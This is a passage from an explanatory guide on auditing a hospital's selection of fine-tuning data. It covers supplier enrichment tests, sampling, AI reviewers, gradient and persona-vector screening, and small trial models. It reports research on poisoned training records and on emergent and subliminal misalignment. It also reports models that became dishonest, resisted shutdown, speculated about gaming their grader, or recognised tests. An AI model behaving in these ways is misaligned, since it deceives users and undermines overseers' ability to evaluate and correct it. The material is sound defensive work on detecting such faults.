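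To judge whether 1.6 is unusual, the auditor compares it with a blind draw. If someone shuffled all 200,000 records and took 10,000 without looking, the number from this supplier would follow the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{N-n}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The top line counts the ways to draw *x* records from this supplier and the rest from the others, and the bottom line counts all possible draws. The average is *kn/N*, which is 200 here, and the standard deviation is

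$$\sqrt{k \cdot \frac{n}{N}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{N-k}{N-1}} \approx 13.6$$

A count of 320 is almost nine standard deviations above the average. The p-value, the probability of a count at least this high in a blind draw, is less than one in a trillion.

The auditor needs both the enrichment factor and the p-value. A supplier with 100 records would also have an enrichment factor of 1.6 if the selector kept eight of them, but a blind draw would keep at least that many about one time in eight. If the selector kept 3,090 records from a supplier with 60,000, that count would be two standard deviations above average, but the enrichment factor would be only 1.03, which is too small to worry about.

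Duplicates can make the test misleading. If the supplier's 4,000 records consist of 100 records repeated 40 times each, a selector like LESS will usually keep or reject all 40 copies together. The standard deviation is then about 87, so a count of 320 could easily occur by chance, though the repetition is itself a fault. The auditor should use the record hashes to remove exact copies before running the test, and a similarity search to find near copies.

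If an auditor tests eight suppliers and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are two standard corrections. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/8, the second with 0.05/7 and so on, and flags suppliers until a p-value is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent at most. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *i*/8 and flags everything up to the last one that passes. It is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flags, so it catches more real cases but allows more false alarms.

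Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.009, 0.015 and 0.04, and the other four are large. Without a correction, the auditor would flag four suppliers. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three and Holm flags one. Since a flag here only leads to closer reading, the hospital can use Benjamini–Hochberg, the more sensitive method. The group comparisons need the same correction if the auditor tests dozens of languages, ages and topics.

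Even with a correction, the test can flag an honest specialist. It assumes that a supplier's records are of average quality, but a selector is meant to favour better ones. If a company sells only well-written answers about medication, a hospital's selector should choose more than a proportional share of its records. The auditor can allow for this by comparing the company's selection rate with the rate for other suppliers' records on the same topic. If the selector kept 8 per cent of medication records from every supplier, this company should have 320 of its 4,000 selected.

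### A supplier who wants its records selected

A dishonest supplier could also have a high enrichment factor. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, studied suppliers who tailor harmful records to score well. These records were meant to teach a model to refuse ordinary requests, repeat false facts, or write insecure code.

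Selectors often kept more of the problem records than a random draw would have. DEITA kept all 93 insecure-code records in a pool of 1,488, while a random draw of the same size would have kept about 14. That is an enrichment factor of 6.67, the highest possible when a selector keeps 15 per cent of a pool. At the hospital's 5 per cent, the maximum would be 20. Models trained on data containing insecure code wrote insecure code in 41 to 56 of 90 tests, depending on the random seed, while models trained on clean data wrote none. Their scores on a general programming test hardly changed.

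Each selector concentrated some kinds of harmful data and reduced others. DEITA concentrated false facts by 3.59 times but slightly diluted the records that taught refusal. IFD, which favours difficult instructions, concentrated refusal records by 6.07 times and kept none of the insecure code. LESS concentrated refusal records by about five times and rejected almost all the false facts. A hospital that tested its selector against one kind of harm would therefore learn little about how it handles the others.

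The selector seems to contribute to the harm mainly through the number of bad records it lets in. In a check with one random seed, 200 false-fact records chosen by IFD did no more damage than 200 drawn at random from the same harmful set. Counting by supplier is therefore a sensible defence, and Ren and colleagues use the hypergeometric test as their first layer of defence. When they shuffled the supplier labels so that no supplier stood out, the test with Holm's correction raised a false alarm in 2.9 to 5.1 per cent of simulations.

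Their second layer selects the data again using two selectors that disagree. It turns each selector's scores into percentile ranks, with the best record at 0, and gives each record the worse of its two ranks:

$$g(i) = \max\{r_1(i),\ r_2(i)\}$$

The records with the lowest values of *g* form the new subset, which is the same size as the old one. A record in the top 1 per cent for one selector and the top 60 per cent for the other has a *g* of 60, so it ranks behind a record in the top 12 and 15 per cent. The second selector is the one whose ranking of the whole pool has the lowest correlation with the first selector's ranking.

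For insecure code, this cut the enrichment factor from 6.67 to zero, and the retrained models wrote no insecure code in the same tests. For false facts, the factor fell from 3.59 to 0.67 and the loss of truthfulness shrank by 75 per cent, though that last figure comes from a single training run. Averaging the two ranks was less effective and let in seven of the insecure-code records. The new subsets kept about 90 to 96 per cent of the clean records that the first selector had rated highly, whereas using the second selector alone would have kept only 51 to 60 per cent.

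The supplier test needs reliable provenance records, and it weakens when the harmful records come from several suppliers. When they came from six, the test detected 48 per cent of false-fact cases and 34 per cent of insecure-code cases using Benjamini–Hochberg, and fewer using Holm. Selection by agreement gives no protection against records that both selectors rank highly. DEITA and IFD, for example, would have been a poor pair for filtering out false facts, because each increased their share in the selected subset. Ren and colleagues tested the second layer on only two kinds of harm, and did not test it against a supplier who writes new records designed to pass both selectors.

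If the hospital's second selector is a general rating of quality, the 60 messages will have less influence over the subset. If both selectors undervalue second-language English, they could shrink that group further, so the auditor should repeat the group counts after any new selection. Computing time is a smaller concern. The second selector took about one hour on a graphics processor for 5,500 records, so 200,000 might take 35 hours.

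### Reading a random sample

Counts can show that something looks odd, but an auditor has to read records to find out what is wrong with them. Reading a random sample lets the auditor draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose the auditor reads 300 of the 10,000 records and finds no faults. If 1 per cent of the subset were bad, a sample of 300 would miss every bad record about 5 per cent of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 100 records are bad. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the proportion of bad records is roughly three divided by the sample size.

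The same reasoning gives the number of readings for a stricter guarantee. If *D* of the *k* selected records are bad, the chance that *m* random readings miss them all is approximately

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{m}{k}\right)^{D}$$

Setting this to 5 per cent for a subset of 10,000 gives:

| Number of bad records to rule out | Readings needed, with no fault found | Hours at two minutes each |
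|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 295 | 10 |
| 50 or more | 580 | 19 |
| 10 or more | 2,590 | 86 |
| Even one | 9,500 | 317 |

Nobody knows how many bad records a subset of this size can safely contain. He et al. weakened a model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless-looking examples, but those examples were the whole training set rather than 1 per cent of a larger one. If the hospital wants to exclude a handful of dangerous dosing errors, reading records at random is too slow, and a pharmacist should check every record that mentions a dose.

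Finding a few faults also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Three bad records in a sample of 300 suggest 100 in the subset, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290. A sample large enough for the whole subset may also be far too small for one group. Only about nine of 300 randomly sampled records would be in Spanish, and even if all nine were clean, more than a quarter of the Spanish records could plausibly be bad. The auditor could instead read all 300 Spanish records in the subset in ten hours.

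These calculations assume that readers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only 80 per cent of bad records, reading 300 records is equivalent to reading about 240 without missing any faults, and the upper limit rises from 100 to 125. The hospital should therefore write down what counts as a fault before anyone starts, and have two people independently read some of the same records.

Percentage agreement between two readers is a poor measure when faults are rare. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a large collection of social media posts about social groups and reports checks for irrelevant posts in random samples of 100 to 150. In one sample of 100, one reader marked two posts as irrelevant and the other marked none. They agreed on 98 per cent of the posts, but on neither of the two marked irrelevant. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement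 and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0. An audit report should give the percentage of agreement, kappa and the number of faults each reader found.

### AI reviewers

A language model can read all 10,000 records in the time a person takes to read a few hundred. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, where it cut labelling costs by about 95 per cent. Before using the model, the company checks it against examples labelled by its policy experts. Afterwards, it sends a random share of each day's items to human reviewers.

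Two error rates matter. Sensitivity, *r*, is the share of bad records that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of good records that it flags by mistake. If a share θ of the records is bad, the reviewer flags

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 10,000 records are bad, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. It flags 40 bad records and 199 good ones. Five out of six flags are wrong, yet the reviewer is very useful, because a person can check all 239 flagged records in eight hours and find 40 of the 50 bad ones. If the same person read 239 records chosen at random, they would expect to find about one bad record.

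The raw number of flags is a bad estimate of the number of faults, however, and it gets worse as faults become rarer. As Dobi and colleagues point out, if only 0.1 per cent of items are bad, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half the flags wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that comes from medical screening, which solves the equation above for θ:

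$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

With the hospital's figures, this correctly gives 0.5 per cent. But the hospital would have to estimate *f* from records that people have already checked. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 6 of 300 good records, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, and the corrected number of bad records anywhere from zero to about 200. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is also unstable when *r* is close to *f*, because the reviewer can then hardly tell bad records from good ones. For rare faults, it is safer to count the ones that people have confirmed and treat the total as a minimum.

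An AI reviewer may flag nothing because it has no way to report the fault. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared automated checks with thorough human review of a system that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the automated checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, they flagged none of 100 conversations, although people found 23 separate defects. The reviewing language model's notes often described the problems, but its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice". Nobody had connected its scores to the pass-or-fail decision either. This was one company's system, but a hospital could easily make the same mistakes.

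Such blind spots make the usual calculation unreliable. A reviewer that catches a random fifth of bad records has less than a 5 per cent chance of missing 14 in a row, but one with no category for unsafe dosing advice might miss every case, however many there are. The hospital can test for this by planting 50 records with known faults of several kinds, counting how many the reviewer flags, and removing all 50 before training. If the reviewer flags 40, its sensitivity for those faults is probably between 66 and 90 per cent, but this estimate doesn't apply to faults that nobody thought to plant.

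AI reviewers can also flag text about some groups more often than text about others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three models that companies and researchers use to detect unsafe text. Two of them agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60), but the third, Meta's Llama Guard, agreed less with either (0.34 and 0.30). Among sentences that at least one simpler filter had flagged, Llama Guard marked 38.1 per cent of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 30.1 per cent for women and 19.4 per cent for men. One of the other models marked a sentence about scraping skin to examine a wart as controversial, which suggests that such models may also wrongly flag medical records.

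Two students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those that the three models flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46). Still, the hospital should have a person confirm each deletion rather than rely on an AI reviewer alone. The auditor should then repeat the group counts, since the deletions may have created a new gap.

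### Reading where faults are likely

An auditor can combine the efficiency of an AI reviewer with the guarantees of a random sample by sampling suspicious records at a higher rate and correcting for this in the estimates. Dobi and colleagues draw items with a probability that rises with a risk score, then weight each item by one over its probability. For the same number of labels, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that ignored risk.

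Suppose an AI reviewer rates 500 of the hospital's records as risky and 9,500 as safe. The auditor reads 200 of the risky records and finds 20 faults, then reads 100 of the safe ones and finds none. The raw fault rate is 20 in 300, or 6.7 per cent, which is far too high because most of the records read were risky. Each risky record in the sample stands for 2.5 in the subset, so the estimate should be 50 faults, or 0.5 per cent of the subset. But with only 100 safe records read, there could still be about 280 faults in the safe group. Targeted reading finds faults quickly, but the auditor also needs to read a decent number of safe records to be reassured about the rest.

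Weighting a sample too heavily towards high risk scores can make the estimate less certain. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the draw by the risk score reduced the estimate's uncertainty by 46 per cent. Weighting it by the fourth power of the score made the uncertainty 2.9 times as large as weighting by the score itself, because a few unlikely draws then carried very large weights.

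The hospital can identify risky records without relying on an AI reviewer. In its manifest, records of unknown origin have an enrichment factor of 1.33, far above what chance would produce. The 1,200 of them in the subset deserve extra reading, as do records from any flagged supplier and those with the highest scores.

Some faults appear only when a reviewer looks at the records together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) asked a language model to spot malicious fine-tuning jobs, most of them built from records that looked harmless one at a time. When it could only open individual records, the model caught 23.1 per cent of the malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Spot checks tended to miss a dataset in which 1 per cent of the records were harmful, but the model found it when other models first summarised every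 part of the file. With all its tools, it caught 56.2 per cent, but those tools included questioning the fine-tuned model, which the hospital's auditor cannot do before training. These rates are rough because the test had only five harmless jobs, and newer models may do better.

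## Predicting what the selected subset will teach the model

The hospital's auditor could count every group, read a fair sample, find no fault in any record, and still approve a subset that makes the assistant behave worse. In a study by He et al., fine-tuning on lists and unit conversions weakened a model's refusals, although almost any reader would have approved those records. Reading a record isn't enough to predict its effect, which also depends on the model and the other 9,999 records.

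The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes that nobody had asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and deceived people in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did not. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, Betley found the effect by accident during an unrelated experiment. A security expert reading the data would have spotted the holes, but would probably have expected the model to write bad code, not to give malicious advice.

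*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines "side-effect misalignment" as a harmful change that the training data does not explicitly target and that appears only when someone tests the fine-tuned model. By this definition, nobody can observe the change before training, so several research groups are trying to predict it.

### Screening by gradients

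The hospital's selector keeps records whose gradients point the same way as those of its 60 messages. A gradient screen needs a set of bad replies and uses the same comparison to remove the records whose gradients most resemble theirs.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this practical for large collections by reducing the computation needed. They took gradients only from the last four blocks of a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, took 61 minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At that speed, the hospital's 200,000 records would take about 13 minutes if they were of similar length.

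Before filtering any data, the researchers tested whether gradients could reveal the link between insecure code and emergent misalignment. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to coding, and kept the clearly harmful answers. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

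The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The reported AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model.

Suppose the scores of good and bad records follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital sets a cut-off that rejects 20 per cent of its good records. It would catch about 76 per cent of the bad ones with an AUC of 0.865, but about 32 per cent with an AUC of 0.604.

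Both models were already behaving harmfully, and the harmful answers came from the models themselves. An auditor working before training has neither a harmful model nor its answers. Reddy and colleagues also found that the gradients of one model's harmful answers do not always work as a guide for another model.

Their larger experiment is closer to the auditor's problem. They compared Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and removed the 20 per cent of examples that matched most closely. They called the remainder SafeTulu, trained three small models on it, and attacked them with GCG, a method that adds a specially optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

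| Model | Trained on all of Tulu 3 (%) | 20% removed by an AI judge (%) | SafeTulu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The AI judge, which scored examples by their content, made almost no difference. The gradient screen cut the attack's success by 22, 21 and 15 per cent relative to ordinary training, but the attack still worked more than a third of the time on two of the three models. SafeTulu models were also the most resistant to an attack that spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, and they mostly kept their scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

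The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply examples of the harm. Reddy and colleagues tested one set of unsafe answers and one broad kind of harm, and did not test for narrower faults such as flattery. If the hospital feared curt replies or careless advice about doses, it would have to write examples of each. The screen would not cover a fault that nobody thought of, because there would be no examples of it.

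The screen also ranks records without showing whether any of them is dangerous. A rule that removes the top 20 per cent will remove 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 records even if all 10,000 are harmless. Some of those 2,000 may be the records that help most with patient messages, because a record that improves medical replies can also weaken refusals.

All six researchers list an affiliation with DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that curation works. They have released SafeTulu, so others can check the result.

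The removed examples included more Python error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. The researchers suggest that very direct examples may teach a model to comply at once, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them separately. The screen also removed English examples at a higher rate than examples in other major languages, so the groups need to be recounted after it, as after any other deletion.

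### Screening by internal traits

Other methods use the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to character traits, and call them persona vectors. To find one for flattery, they tell the model to flatter, then tell it not to, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, makes its responses more flattering.

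A persona vector can also score training data. One way is to compare the activations for a record's reply with the activations for the reply the model would have given anyway:

$$\text{shift}(z) = \langle a(\text{record's reply}) - a(\text{model's own reply}),\ v \rangle$$

Here *a* is the average activation over a reply and *v* is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vector for flattery were (0.6, 0.8). If the record's reply gave (3, 1) and the model's own reply gave (2, 0.5), the shift would be 2.6 − 1.6 = 1. A positive score means training on the record would probably push the model towards flattery. Reddy and colleagues describe a similar method, DataShield, which ranks records by how far they move a model along a direction for complying rather than refusing.

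This approach has some support. *Where is the Mind?* reports experiments from 2025 in which persona vectors predicted, and could control, the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. By its account, emergent misalignment happens because moving the whole model in an "evil" direction fits insecure code more efficiently than learning a special rule for code. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in the training of OLMo 3, an open model, still steered the finished version. If that holds more widely, a developer could extract a set of vectors once and use them to screen many datasets.

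Whether it holds is unsettled. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract a vector for some traits, although researchers could take one from a related fine-tuned model. The paper leaves open whether its results transfer to other models or still hold after fine-tuning, and a hospital about to fine-tune a model needs to know both. Persona vectors also share the gradient screen's weakness that someone has to name the trait first.

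Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, work in the opposite direction. They average the activations over a whole dataset, add that average to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions, and see how its answers change. The idea is to imitate the effect of training without doing any. They tried this on four datasets that had been cleared of any visible reference to the thing they promoted. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each one as its favourite:

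| Favourite | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method's predictions are rough, but they improve on a keyword search and an AI reviewer, which detected nothing in any of these datasets. The predictions were about right for pandas and the United Kingdom and much too low for Reagan. For New York, the method predicted a rise, but the preference collapsed. That preference also collapsed after training on ordinary data, so the method may have missed a general effect of fine-tuning rather than the bias in the data.

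The test conditions were also easier than an auditor's would be. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, but an auditor would have to fix the strength in advance. Every example in their datasets carried the bias, whereas the hospital's subset mixes biased and normal records, a case they left for later work.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to avoid naming traits in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can label. They apply it to a preference dataset, which has two answers to each question, one marked as better, and look for features that differ between the preferred and rejected answers. On Dolci, a widely used open collection, this led them to discover that training on the data made a model easier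 to trick into giving harmful answers.

The hospital has no pairs of answers, but it could similarly compare its 10,000 selected records with the 190,000 rejected ones. The auditor could then investigate the features that differ most, without having to guess the fault in advance. Nobody appears to have tested this on a targeted selector.

Deleting data does not always remove an unwanted trait. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5 per cent of a training set to teach traits such as overconfidence, then tried four ways of preventing the model from learning them. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread thinly through the text. Two methods worked more consistently: steering the model during training, and adding an instruction that asked for the trait so that the model was less likely to adopt it as a habit. If the hospital's problem is a slightly impatient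 tone across thousands of records, deleting the worst few hundred may achieve little.

### Effects that no single record shows

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by giving a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, having it write sequences of numbers, and training a "student" model on the numbers. The student often acquired the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

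For the hospital, this mainly concerns synthetic records. If a supplier generated its data with a model that had an odd trait, the records could carry that trait even if every one of them read well. The effect is strongest when the generator and the model being trained come from the same original model, which is another reason to name the generator in the provenance record. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that some models hardly pick up such traits under the usual training settings but do so after small changes to those settings. A single test that finds no transferred trait therefore does not show that a dataset is safe for every later use.

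A more troubling result for anyone who uses a selector comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (ICML 2026), who chose subsets of an ordinary preference dataset without writing or changing any examples. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* showed that training on such a subset can give a model an unrelated trait. One subset contained no Spanish, yet a model trained on it replied in Spanish. Others gave models a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The same subsets worked on models from different families.

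Hu and colleagues repeated this with two traits that matter more. They chose 25,000 preference pairs from about 740,000, or roughly 3.4 per cent, which is close to the hospital's 5 per cent. One subset made models sycophantic (prone to flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes), and another made them misaligned. Both subsets had these effects on five models, four of them unrelated to the model used to select the data. Training on a random subset did not have the same effect.

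Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this as the sum of many small effects. Almost any example pushes a model very slightly towards or away from any given trait. These pushes mostly cancel out in a random subset, but they add up when the selected examples tend to push in the same direction.

A simple calculation shows why readers would miss this. Suppose each record pushes the hospital's assistant towards sycophancy by an amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The pushes of 10,000 random records usually add up to within 200 of zero. If the selector happens to pick 10,000 records whose average push is 0.1, the total is 1,000. Even if an auditor could measure each push exactly, the average for a sample of 300 selected records would have a margin of error of about 0.11, so the auditor could not be confident that the subset leaned at all. Real auditors cannot measure the push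 by reading, so they are even less likely to detect a lean.

It is unclear how much this should worry the hospital. The researchers deliberately looked for subsets with hidden effects, while the hospital's selector looks for good medical replies. The selector could still pick a subset with hidden effects if the 60 model replies shared an unnoticed habit, such as never contradicting a patient, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. The effect may also be weaker in the hospital's kind of data. Aden-Ali and colleagues say ordinary question-and-answer data is often less varied than preference data, which makes this kind of selection less effective.

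Hu and colleagues have made some progress on detection by searching for a written instruction that would make a model not trained on a dataset give the replies in it. For number sequences from teacher models that favor a particular animal, the method found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also found signs of sycophancy and misalignment in the selected preference data, and almost always returned bland instructions for random data.

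The hospital could run such a search on its 10,000 records, but it would probably learn only that they come from a polite medical assistant. The researchers warn that a single instruction may capture only the most obvious effect of a dataset. Some of the instructions they recovered also contained invented details, including one with a digression about carbohydrates. They tested the method only on datasets built to have a hidden effect.

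### How well people and AI predict side effects

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can predict such effects by reading the data. The researchers, from the non-profit lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a program that searches for normal-looking datasets with unexpected effects, and it found 6,575, each with about 150 examples. The effects covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and giving instructions for self-harm. In one case, a model trained on everyday questions and answers began to respond to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

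They then showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 people. These participants were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right in 86 per cent.

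Random guessing scores as high as 50 per cent because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, and the researchers accepted any of them as correct. If only the behaviour that the program had aimed for counts, the human experts scored 21 per cent, the model 57 per cent, and guessing 12.5 per cent. The model's higher score under the looser rule also depends heavily on one answer. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time would have scored 67 per cent under the looser rule, more than the human experts did.

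The comparison still suggests that the hospital should ask both a strong model and its own staff for predictions. But the participants had an easier task than an auditor, who has to decide whether a dataset has any side effect at all. They knew that every dataset had one, and they chose from a short list.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading AI models could predict the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, which gave more than 5,000 cases. They then asked the AI models whether each kind of behaviour would clearly increase. On a test set balanced between yes and no, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 per cent, no better than chance.

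A more structured forecaster did better. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how consistently it pushes towards a given behaviour and how strongly it pushes towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines those ratings with how common the behaviour usually is after fine-tuning and how often the model already showed it before fine-tuning. The forecaster reached 69.7 per cent accuracy on the balanced test and an AUC of 0.801. The hospital could use such a forecast to decide which faults to test for, but a forecast that is wrong in about three of every ten cases would be a poor reason to approve a subset.

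Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data usually behaved better. In longer simulated conversations, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 points after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full data, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit over removing the same number of examples at random was mixed even on the multiple-choice tests. Anyone who filters data needs this comparison, because a smaller dataset can change a model's behaviour regardless of which examples were removed.

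### Business training that led to dishonesty

Large developers face the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a problem with some of the training given to the previous model, Opus 4.7. That training focused on business skills and on standing up to hostile agents. Anthropic found that it had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8.

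The change made the model less successful in a simulation where it runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at its highest effort setting, while Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992. Opus 4.8 no longer showed the dishonest behaviour in the simulation, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

Opus 4.8 was also less robust in some security tests. When attackers hid instructions in what the model saw while operating a computer, a single attempt succeeded 7.14 per cent of the time without extra safeguards, compared with 0.46 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not attribute this to the missing training, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the two are probably connected. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks through web pages better than Opus 4.7 did, but that comparison is unfair to Opus 4.7 because the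 testers had designed the attacks against it.

The card's account is short and includes no measurement of how much the business training contributed, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the link is. The case still suggests that the same data can teach both useful and harmful lessons. Anthropic removed the whole block, and the model lost some of each. The company says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

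A separate section of the card, "Training data review", describes a check made between screening the data and testing the finished model. Despite its title, the section covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards successful attempts at a task. AI tools summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated how surprising or worrying each one was, and researchers read the summaries at many points during training. In about 0.1 per cent of episodes, the model produced speculation about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A hospital that fine-tunes on fixed examples has no such transcripts, but it can save checkpoints during training and test each one with questions.

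### Training a small trial model

Since prediction is unreliable, the hospital can train a small model on the subset and see what it learns. Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on their panda data in 42 minutes on one graphics processor. The hospital's records may be longer, but a trial with a smaller model should take hours rather than weeks.

The trial needs a baseline, because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour a little. The hospital could train a small model three times on its selected subset, with different random seeds, and three times on 10,000 random records from the pool. It would then give all six models the same 500 test messages. The messages should go well beyond the assistant's normal work and include harmful requests, false claims from patients and questions unrelated to medicine.

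Suppose the models trained on the selected records agree with a patient's false claim in 135 of 1,500 replies (9 per cent), and the models trained on random records do so in 60 (4 per cent). That gap is far too large to come from chance in sampling the replies. If all three runs on the selected subset show the higher rate, the selection has probably made the assistant more sycophantic.

The hospital can now try to trace the fault to its source. The trial provides real examples of the bad behaviour, which removes the gradient screen's main difficulty. The auditor can use the 135 bad replies as the target and look for records with similar gradients. The insecure-code experiment did almost exactly this when it traced a trained model's own bad answers back to its data. Its two AUC figures suggest that tracing may work well or only slightly better than chance, depending on the model.

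Deleting the suspicious records is not enough, because the selector would replace them with the next-best matches for the same 60 messages. The auditor should also use the scores in the selection manifest to see which messages led the selector to choose those records. If most of the records scored highly against five replies in which a nurse agrees with a mistaken patient, the hospital should rewrite those replies, approve a new version of the file and run the selector again. A second trial would show whether the change worked, and a third, with the same number of records deleted at random, would show whether it mattered which records were deleted.

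Ye and colleagues' results give some reason to trust a trial on a small model. They found all their side effects in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on the same datasets. The effect appeared in all five models in 72 per cent of cases, and 82 per cent of the datasets affected a model eight times as large. When AI reviewers had failed to predict the effect, it appeared in all five models in only 53 per cent of cases. A trial is therefore less reliable for surprising effects, which are the ones the hospital most needs to find.

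Those percentages measure how often a fault in a small model turns up in others. The hospital also needs to know how often a large model develops a fault that the small one lacked, which the percentages don't measure because the researchers started only from effects that the small model had. A bad trial is therefore good evidence against a subset, stronger than the evidence a clean trial gives in its favour. In the forecasting study, an AI model that was given the results of training weaker models on the same data made worse predictions than the structured forecaster, which was given no trial results.

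A trial can miss faults for other reasons:

- **Nobody tests for them.** A team with no questions about, say, eating disorders will not learn that the model now handles them badly.
- **They are rare.** If 300 test replies are all acceptable, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, by the same rule that applies to sampling records.
- **They vary between runs.** Ye and colleagues found that some side effects disappeared when they trained again on the same data, so one clean run may be luck.
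- **They need a long conversation or a trigger.** A test with single questions will not reveal a model that gives way after twenty messages. A dishonest supplier could also plant records that cause harm only when a particular phrase appears.
- **The model recognises the test.** The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks 79 per cent of the time. A small trial model is probably worse at this, but a larger assistant might behave better in tests than with patients.

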